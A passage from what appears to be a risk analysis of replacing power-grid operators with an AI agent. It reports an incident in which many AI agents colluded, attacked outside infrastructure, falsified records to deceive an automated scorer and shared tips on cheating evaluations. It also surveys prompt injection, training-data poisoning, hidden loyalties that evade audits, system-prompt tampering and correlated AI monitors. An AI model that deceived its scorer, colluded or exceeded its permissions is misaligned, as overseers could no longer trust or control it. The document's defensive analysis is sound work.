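The agents also put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scoring system, and METR found only weak and rare signs that they were trying to hide from people. This finding is less certain than the message counts because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave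 a misleading account.

### Hundreds of copies and no grudge

No evidence suggests that the agents acted out of greed, resentment or other motives familiar from human cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Credit checks and interviews about foreign contacts are meant to detect motives that these agents didn't have. The closest thing to a warning sign in their background was a growing habit, during training, of getting around obstacles.

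Collusion on this scale is also unfamiliar. In a few days, 700 of OpenAI's agents became attackers, while at the known rate, four million American clearance holders would take almost 500 years to produce 700 spies. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test because the results might help the rest. Human conspirators have to find each other and build trust, and each new recruit might report them. Recruitment was easy for the agents because they were mostly copies of one model and many had the same problem to solve.

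The intrusion was closer to one incident with 700 attackers than to 700 separate cases. The attackers shared a model, a test and a message board, and they read each other's arguments for joining. This was a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. The right denominator for estimating a rate would therefore be the number of comparable test campaigns, which OpenAI has not published.

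### Safeguards the agents did not have

Nearly every condition of the test made misbehavior more likely. OpenAI asked the agents to hack, removed the usual filters, let some of them reason far more than customers can pay for, and ran tens of thousands of them on a test in which a fifth of the tasks had never been solved. An agent in ordinary commercial use would face few of these conditions, so the incident can't show how often a production system under normal safeguards would do something similar.

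In OpenAI's tests after the incident, the instructions and software around its products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it sells the safeguards it tested.

METR did not check those claims, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The scope also excluded the months of training before the incident and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text, but METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

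OpenAI also left the exact prompt out of its technical report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But METR established that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, so an unclear rule is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The behavior appeared in more than one test. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. That case and the message boards in May and June also came from OpenAI's own testing. More such examples make it more likely that the tendency is real, but they don't show how well the safeguards in a finished product contain it.

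Even a hundredfold reduction is hard to turn into a forecast. If 20,000 agents had taken the test and 700 (3.5%) had attacked, the reduction would leave seven attackers. Seven might be too few to start a movement, in which case the safeguards would work even better than the figure suggests, but a single agent started the main message board. The utility would run a few agents at most and wouldn't ask them to hack anything, so neither 3.5% nor 0.035% belongs in its estimate for the control room.

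## Estimating the risk that someone else steers the model

Automating the control room would take 60 operators off the list of people who could black out the city, but it would add the people who train the model, write its instructions, supply its software or produce the text it reads. The utility knows its operators by name, but it may never meet most of the people added to the list, and some of them don't work for any company it has a contract with.

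The danger here is compromise, and the number of people who could compromise the agent depends on the access they would need.

| Way to influence the model | Access needed | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads at work | A way to put text in front of it | Customers, suppliers, anyone who can edit a web page it opens |
| Training data | A way to get text into the developer's collection | Members of the public, contractors who write training examples |
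| Standing instructions | Permission to edit them | The utility's administrators, the supplier's engineers |
| Model updates | A part in training or releasing them | The developer's staff and contractors |
| The model's weights | Access to the stored files | A few of the developer's staff, data-center administrators, intruders |

Many of the people who could steer the model are developer-side insiders, meaning people at the developer, the supplier or the utility who can change how the model behaves. The rest are outsiders, who need much less access to steer the model than they would to operate the grid by hand.

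### Text the model reads at work

An AI agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent treats them as commands from its user. The attacker doesn't need a password. If the control-room agent read customers' outage reports, anyone in the city could send it hidden instructions.

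Developers have made these attacks much harder. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. But OpenAI has admitted that nobody may ever solve the problem completely.

A 2% success rate within 15 attempts is less comforting if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that rate would mean about a 1 in 740 chance per attempt. The attacker would then have an even chance of succeeding within about 515 attempts, and emails take little effort to send. But real attempts aren't independent. Some attacks would fail no matter how often someone repeated them, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

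Even a measured attack success rate of zero can be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that system, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test measured resistance to the attacks it included and Rehberger looked for one it had left out.

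Newer models still appear vulnerable to attack. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks, includes attacks that the company says work on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As an AI security company, PromptArmor benefits from finding such weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

The utility can't do much about the success rate, but it controls what the agent reads. If the agent reads only authenticated sensor readings and orders from the grid operator, outsiders have almost nowhere to hide an instruction. The agent would also be less useful, though. For example, it couldn't act on an emailed storm warning.

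### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so a stranger can add to a model's training data by publishing something online. Data poisoning means planting material in that data to teach the model a hidden behavior. The usual result is a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular piece of text, the trigger, appears in the model's input.

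Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

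However, the hidden behavior was trivial: the models produced gibberish when they met the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a far larger commercial model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

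A more recent experiment tested a behavior that should worry a utility more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small agents to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. When the prompt contained an ordinary-looking trigger, which could turn up in the victim's own files, the largest agent issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, it did so for 10.5%.

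In both figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. The average rate on a single try could be as low as 8% for the ordinary-looking trigger, which is still alarming for an agent that would encounter the trigger every day. In ordinary use, the poisoned agents gave almost no sign of the backdoor. They never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts and scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability, so a utility that ran only routine acceptance tests would have approved them.

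At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens (words or word fragments), much more than the roughly 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' largest agent still sometimes responded to the trigger when the poisoned share fell to 1 in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the ordinary-looking trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 92.7% for the largest. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models lost more of the poisoning's effect. Text planted in public discussions made models favor one name over another, and later training left about 40% of that effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the larger ones. The results may differ because ordinary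 training keeps correcting a general preference but doesn't correct a response whose trigger never comes up. Both studies tested models far smaller than those a utility would buy.

Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way past the model's safety rules. Pliny acted alone and had no access to DeepSeek.

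An outsider who tries this has to hope that the developer collects the text and that it gets through the filters. Someone who prepares the training data has a much better idea of what will get through.

### The unauthorized changes to Grok

Training changes a model's behavior slowly, but a deployer can change it in minutes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, twice had to explain a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

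In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it.

It isn't clear whether anyone reviewed the prompt change. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asking whether people could really edit the prompt without review, and another user replying that of course they couldn't. The Decoder (2025) reported that the review process had missed the change. The distinction matters because a missing review and a careless one need different remedies.

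The May incident was more serious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement published by VentureBeat that the change had violated company policy and that the existing review process "was circumvented".

xAI did not name the person or give a motive. Nor did it say how many people could have made either change. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the company also left unexplained how an unauthorized person had such extensive access. The public record therefore supports a minimum of one person on each occasion and no upper limit. The utility should find out whether a single engineer could rewrite its own agent's instructions in the same way.

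After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to respond to bad answers around the clock. The review requirement is the most useful for a control room because it applies a two-person rule to the model's instructions. Publication helps only if the published text is the text in use, and a utility might not want attackers to read it. The response team would probably be too slow, since Grok gave its strange answers for several hours and a city can lose power in seconds.

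Both changes were also unusually easy to notice. Users could read the prompt in February, and the odd replies in May were obvious to them. A control-room agent has no public users to notice a change. If someone told it to behave differently on one freezing night, the staff might see nothing wrong until that night.

### Model updates and stolen weights

A utility that guards its own instructions still depends on the supplier's updates. Each update may involve fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Martin and Mercer note that the people who do this work for technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. This is not evidence that they are dishonest, but it means the utility knows far less about them than about its operators.

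Souly and colleagues repeated their poisoning experiment at the fine-tuning stage and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, although few researchers have studied how practical that would be.

Customers can also supply training data. According to Pistillo and colleagues, developers have reportedly used Defense Department data to fine-tune models. If so, the list of people who might steer the model should include anyone who could alter that data before training.

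Even without an attack, an update can also change how an agent's actions are approved. In mid-August 2026, the automatic safety check that Rehberger defeated became the default in Claude Code, replacing prompts that ask the user for permission. That may be sensible for programmers, but a utility would want a contract that bars its supplier from making the same change in a control room.

The most direct way to alter a model is to change its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. Someone who changed the stored weights could change the agent's behavior without touching its instructions. Stealing the weights leaves the utility's copy unchanged, but the thief can study the stolen copy in private and look for attacks that work on the original.

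There seems to be no public count of either kind of incident from which to calculate a rate. Banerjee and Aarne say that theft has received growing attention, partly because the research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting weights, while there is no equivalent for tampering. They list foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits. The threat from AI agents is less speculative than it once sounded, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure in July 2026.

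Like staff with security clearances, employees of AI companies may be targets for recruitment or have motives of their own. TechSpot reported in October 2026 on the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng. One untested accusation isn't enough to estimate the rate of insider incidents, but it suggests that an AI company's insider-risk program should cover meeting rooms as well as servers.

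A utility could avoid some of this exposure by running a model on its own computers. It could then check that the weights had not changed since it tested them, and test each update before installing it. This would protect it from later tampering but not from anything already in the model when it arrived.

### Hidden loyalties

Someone with enough influence over training might want to give the model a hidden loyalty, which is broader than a single command tied to a single trigger. A model with a hidden loyalty secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group and otherwise behaves normally. The beneficiary could be a foreign government, a political faction or the head of the company that made the model.

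Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, though they expect this may change soon. Narrower loyalties are already possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small and medium-sized models to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the acts would benefit one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to bring it out, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions, and at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

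The researchers then tried to find it with black-box audits, in which auditors can question a model but can't inspect its internal workings. They gave the auditors different amounts of information.

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any method |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The conditions that activate the loyalty, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
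| The beneficiary, but not the conditions | 17% |

The 17% was 5 of 30 answers. Even knowing both facts was not enough to establish whether a model had been trained to be loyal. An automated auditor that knew them drew out the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of its runs, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs with a version of the smallest model that had no loyalty training.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random examples from each of several datasets. Where one example in eight was poisoned, 5 of the 7 examples with the most alarming rating were poisoned. Where one in 32 was poisoned, 1 of the 3 examples with that rating was. The counts are tiny, and the highest rating probably missed more than half of the poisoned examples in the first sample, which would contain 12 or 13 on average. Even one correctly flagged example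 could still prompt an investigation. However, the developer holds the training data and the utility doesn't, so the developer controls the most promising check on its own staff.

The experiment may make hidden loyalties look harder to find than they are, because it did not test methods that examine a model's internals, some of which have recovered hidden objectives in other studies. Installing the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000, so an insider would have to slip a lot of material past colleagues. The loyalty also appeared less reliably outside the researchers' own test conversations. But a utility that only questioned its agent would be in the same position as the auditors who found nothing, because it wouldn't know whose interests to ask about.

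### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also influence a model openly, by restricting what customers may do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon treated one supplier's restrictions as a national-security risk.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not accept Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), the government's central argument for the designation was that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic replied that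 the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but barred the government from turning a contract dispute into a wider campaign, such as telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

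On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. At the end of September, one designation was still blocked, but the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work were restricted.

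The courts were deciding what the law allowed, so neither ruling helps estimate how often a supplier misuses its influence. The disputed restrictions were also the opposite of a hidden loyalty, since Anthropic had stated them and the Pentagon could reject them. The government's concern still applies to any supplier, including one with no stated restrictions, because whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse to do. Those refusals can also be a safeguard, as a human operator's can (see "Dividing authority between people and AI systems").

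The main question for the utility is whether the supplier's terms or training could make the agent refuse to disconnect a district in an emergency. Cutting off homes in winter looks harmful out of context, so an agent trained to avoid harm might hesitate even when disconnection is necessary. The managers should settle this question with the supplier and test the agent's response before they remove the operators.

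### Counting the people behind the model

The managers can use all this to list everyone who can change the agent's behavior, grouped by what they can change. The control room and the numbers below are invented.

| Group | What they can change | People | Able to act alone | Vetting the utility can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's administrators | Instructions and permissions | 5 | 5 | The same checks as operators |
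| The supplier's engineers | Settings and the software around the model | 20 | 4 | A criminal-record check, required by contract |
| The developer's staff with access to training or weights | The model itself | 150 | Unknown | The developer's own description |
| Contractors who write or rate training examples | What the model learns | 800 | Unknown | None |
| Outsiders who can send the agent text | What it reads | No fixed number | Anyone can try | None |

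In this example, the number of identifiable people to account for rises from 60 to 975. More worryingly, at least nine people could now change the agent's behavior without anyone else's agreement, and five of them work for the utility. Under the two-person rule, no operator could act alone.

The total alone is a poor measure of risk. Each of the 800 contractors has a small influence on the model and probably no idea that it will run a power grid, so one with a grudge against the city would find it hard to act on. An administrator could do far more damage with one edit. The developer's engineers are less likely than a local operator to have a quarrel with the utility, but a foreign intelligence service might prefer to recruit one of the engineers, because a change to the model could reach every customer that uses it.

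The managers cannot count outsiders, so they should count the channels that bring text to the agent. For each channel, they can write down who can add text and whether the agent needs to read that channel. They should also assume that a thief who steals an administrator's password takes the administrator's place in the table.

The comparison with the operators belongs in the last column. The managers can ask the supplier and the developer whether they do anything like the government's continuous vetting for the people in each row, how often they repeat their checks, and who acts on a warning. A company's assurance that it "screens employees" may not cover its contractors.

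Nobody knows how much screening reduces harm, so the managers can't calculate how much more dangerous, if at all, a group with weaker vetting is. They do have less evidence that such a group is safe, which is a good reason to shorten the list where that is easy. If the utility required two administrators to approve every change to the instructions, none of the five who can now act alone could still do so. If the developer won't say how many people can alter the model, the managers should leave that entry as "unknown" rather than count it as zero when they compare the agent with the operators.

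## Comparing the two risks on one scale

The utility's managers can't directly compare a misconduct rate per operator with a percentage of test runs or a list of people who could steer the agent. They first have to convert each into expected yearly harm, which is the average loss per year if the utility kept the same arrangement for a very long time.

### From chances to yearly harm

For each way that things can go wrong,

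expected yearly harm = *n* × *a* × *g* × *L*

where *n* is the number of opportunities in a year, *a* is the chance that an opportunity leads to a harmful attempt, *g* is the chance that the attempt gets through the checks, and *L* is the loss if it does. The managers work this out separately for betrayal (misalignment, in the agent's case), compromise and honest error, and then add up the results. An honest mistake counts as an "attempt" here, although nobody means any harm by it.

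Mistakes, deception and sabotage need separate calculations because they differ in more than frequency. A second operator might spot a colleague's mistyped command but fall for the same forged order that fooled the colleague. The losses also differ because a saboteur can wait for a freezing night, when the harm would be greater, while a mistake can happen at any time.

The units of *n* and *a* have to match. For betrayal, the natural unit is one operator working for one year. For misalignment, it is one decision, and *a* is then the *q* × *r* used earlier for AI models, where *q* is the share of decisions that put the agent under pressure and *r* is the chance that it then misbehaves.

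### Sixty operators and one agent

If each operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to black out the city, the top of the range estimated in "Estimating how often trusted people cause harm", sixty operators would make 0.006 attempts a year. If the second operator fails to stop 5% of attempts, 0.0003 attempts would succeed each year, or about one every 3,300 years.

This comparison assumes that the agent makes 20,000 decisions a year, not the 10,000 used in the earlier example. To match the operators' 0.006 attempts, it can misbehave in at most 3 in 10 million decisions (0.006 / 20,000). That comparison is fair only if someone checks the agent's decisions as reliably as the second operator checks the first operator's. An agent that acted alone would have to match the operators' 0.0003 successes, so it could misbehave in at most 1.5 in 100 million decisions.

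The other causes also need assumptions. Every input in the table below is invented, and the agent has a human approver who misses 5% of harmful actions. Nobody has measured the real misalignment rate, so the table uses one that matches the operators' attempts.

| Cause | Opportunities per year | Chance of an attempt | Chance it gets through | Loss | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
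| Operators: betrayal | 60 operators | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $500 million | $150,000 |
| Operators: compromise | 1 serious outside attack | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | $500 million | $100,000 |
| Operators: honest error | 20,000 decisions | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Agent: misalignment | 20,000 decisions | 3 in 10 million | 5% | $500 million | $150,000 |
| Agent: compromise | 1 serious outside attack | 1 in 100 | 5% | $500 million | $250,000 |
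| Agent: honest error | 20,000 decisions | 1 in a million | 5% | $20 million | $20,000 |

The operators' total is $450,000 a year and the agent's is $420,000. The inputs were chosen to make the totals nearly equal, so that it is easy to see which changes would reverse their order. In the operators' compromise row, a forged order has a 20% chance of getting through because both operators would read the same order.

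Without an approver, everything the agent attempted would get through, and its total would rise twentyfold to $8.4 million.

### Why it takes 10 million clean trials

The managers could try to confirm the rate of 3 in 10 million by running the agent in a simulator and counting harmful attempts. The calculation is the one used for the operators' clean record. If the chance of a harmful attempt is *p* per decision and the trials are independent, *n* decisions without one have a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

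(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works well for samples of more than about 30. For the agent, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million after 10 million trials with no harmful attempt, which is 500 years' worth of decisions. A single harmful attempt during the test would raise the number of trials needed to about 16 million. An agent that acted alone would need 200 million trials with no harmful attempt.

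This test is somewhat unfair, because the operators couldn't pass it either. If they were judged only on their own clean record, which is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 400 a year, an agent could match them with 400,000 clean trials. The operators' lower figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from records of millions of other people in positions of trust, and no such records exist yet for AI agents.

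*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this kind of mismatch. Someone who uses the 3/*n* rule for one option and an ordinary estimate for the other compares a pessimistic number with a neutral one. The pessimism also compounds when people multiply several upper bounds, as they might in the formula for expected harm.

A Bayesian calculation avoids the mismatch by combining the test results with what the managers believed beforehand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is. After the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, this observer should give it a chance of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of lasting a further time *t*, and so even odds of lasting as long again. For the agent, the chance of at least one harmful attempt in the first year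 falls to 0.006 after about 3.3 million clean trials, which is a third of the number required under the 3/*n* rule but still huge.

Prior beliefs can make a much bigger difference. Suppose the managers think there is a 90% chance that the agent misbehaves in 1 in 100 million decisions and a 10% chance that it misbehaves in 1 in 10,000. The average rate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is more than 30 times too high, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate. About 40,000 trials without misbehavior would make the higher rate unlikely enough to bring the average below 3 in 10 million.

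This shortcut works only because the managers assumed that an agent that isn't bad must be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with the example of a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The tester has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also says that prior information is especially valuable when nothing has gone wrong yet, and recommends stating it candidly instead of choosing deliberately conservative numbers. The managers should at least write down their prior beliefs so that someone else can dispute them. If a bad agent can recognize a test and behave well in it, clean trials don't reduce the doubt at all.

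### What the trials would have to be like

Engineers have already faced this problem with flight-control computers and similar systems at NASA, which Butler and Finelli (1993) examined in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

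Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause frequent errors show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

The control room is an easier case than an aircraft. Its target of 0.006 attempts a year is about 7 in 10 million per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also note an exception for systems that act slowly but can be tested quickly. By their figures, a system that receives one input a day but can be tested ten times a second needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach a standard that would take a million years for a flight computer. An agent that makes two or three decisions an hour falls between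 these two cases. If each simulated decision took a minute, a thousand copies of the agent could finish 10 million trials in a week.

So the main obstacle is trusting the test, rather than running enough trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument after 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulator was faithful and whether the method of judging the results could be trusted. Testing the agent requires judging whether each of 10 million decisions was harmful. No human team could read them all, and an AI judge that shared the agent's blind spots would pass the harmful decisions the test is meant to find.

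The trials also have to resemble the real job and be independent of each other. Replaying ordinary weekdays 10 million times in a simulator gives almost no evidence about how the agent would handle a freezing night with two failed sensors. If engineers write 10,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times, and the agent reacts nearly the same way every time, the effective number of trials is closer to 10,000 than 10 million. The upper bound would then be 3 in 10,000, which is a thousand times too high.

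Finally, the result applies only to the version the engineers tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure can restore confidence. A supplier that updates its model every few months would have to start that run again after each update.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while acknowledging that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

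### Evidence besides testing

A developer's track record is the most obvious alternative. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion, a method that has produced *n* good products out of *n* has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of producing another good one. A developer whose last eight models all behaved well in control rooms would therefore have a 90% chance of succeeding with the ninth. The remaining 10% doubt is far more than a target of 3 in 10 million allows. The calculation also assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight.

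Mathematical proof could in principle replace testing, but it needs an exact statement of what the system must never do, and "never disconnect the city without good reason" is not exact. Proofs can also contain errors or rest on an inaccurate description of the world. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although the tools had improved, nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

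Finding out what makes an agent misbehave is more promising. Suppose the managers had good reason to believe that the agent misbehaves only when it has no permitted way to do its job, and found from their logs that this situation arises in one decision in 100,000, or once every five years. The agent could then misbehave in up to 3% of those situations and still meet the target of 3 in 10 million. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 trials of that situation without misbehavior would be enough to show this. Random testing would need about 10 million trials to include that situation 100 times.

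Targeted trials require far less testing, but this advantage depends on having found every kind of pressure that matters. The incidents of 2026 surprised developers who knew their models well. Targeted trials are still the best use of a limited testing budget, as long as nobody treats the result as a bound on the risk from pressures they haven't thought of.

The managers can also change the system so that it depends less on the agent. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing critical systems so that their reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities nobody can measure. Littlewood and Strigini similarly favor simple safety devices that are as separate as possible from the main controls. The utility might install a relay that allows large disconnections only when the grid's frequency has dropped, a sign that demand exceeds supply.

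Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If the relay failed to stop only one in 10,000 wrongful disconnections, an agent with no human approver could misbehave in 1.5 of every 10,000 decisions and still match the operators' 0.0003 successes a year. About 20,000 clean trials would support the claim that the agent misbehaves no more often than that, compared with the 200 million needed without the relay.

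That calculation assumes that the agent can't reprogram the relay or feed it a false frequency reading, and that the relay's failures are independent of the agent's misbehavior. Independence might hold for an agent that is merely faulty, but it would not hold for one that was looking for the relay's weak spot.

### When the second approver is a copy

The 5% figure for a second approver also assumes independence. If the utility replaced the human approver with a copy of the agent, the two would have the same training and perhaps the same instructions. Whatever led the agent to propose a harmful action might then lead the copy to approve it. If the copy missed 60% of harmful actions instead of 5%, the number of misaligned actions getting through would rise twelvefold, from 0.0003 a year (one every 3,300 years) to 0.0036 a year (one every 280 years).

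The 60% is an assumption, but measurements suggest that it is reasonable even for models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each wrong about 8% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. If two models each make errors at rate *m* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

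*m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*)

These figures give about 60%. Two approvers who each missed 5% of harmful actions, with the same correlation, would share 58% of their misses. A true copy could well share more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap in a comparison of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it measures something different from the miss rate above. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

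More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend and warned that it could cause correlated failures when AI models supervise each other. A utility that chose the two most accurate models on the market might therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

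Adding more models doesn't help much. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, statisticians calculate an effective number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy.

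People share errors too. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators on three sets of questions ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, well short of full independence but about twice the figures for the models. The comparison probably favors people, because the "right" answer to each question was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote programs for the same missile-interception task, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical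 mistake. Yet taking a majority vote within groups of three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131, although independent failures would have brought the average below one.

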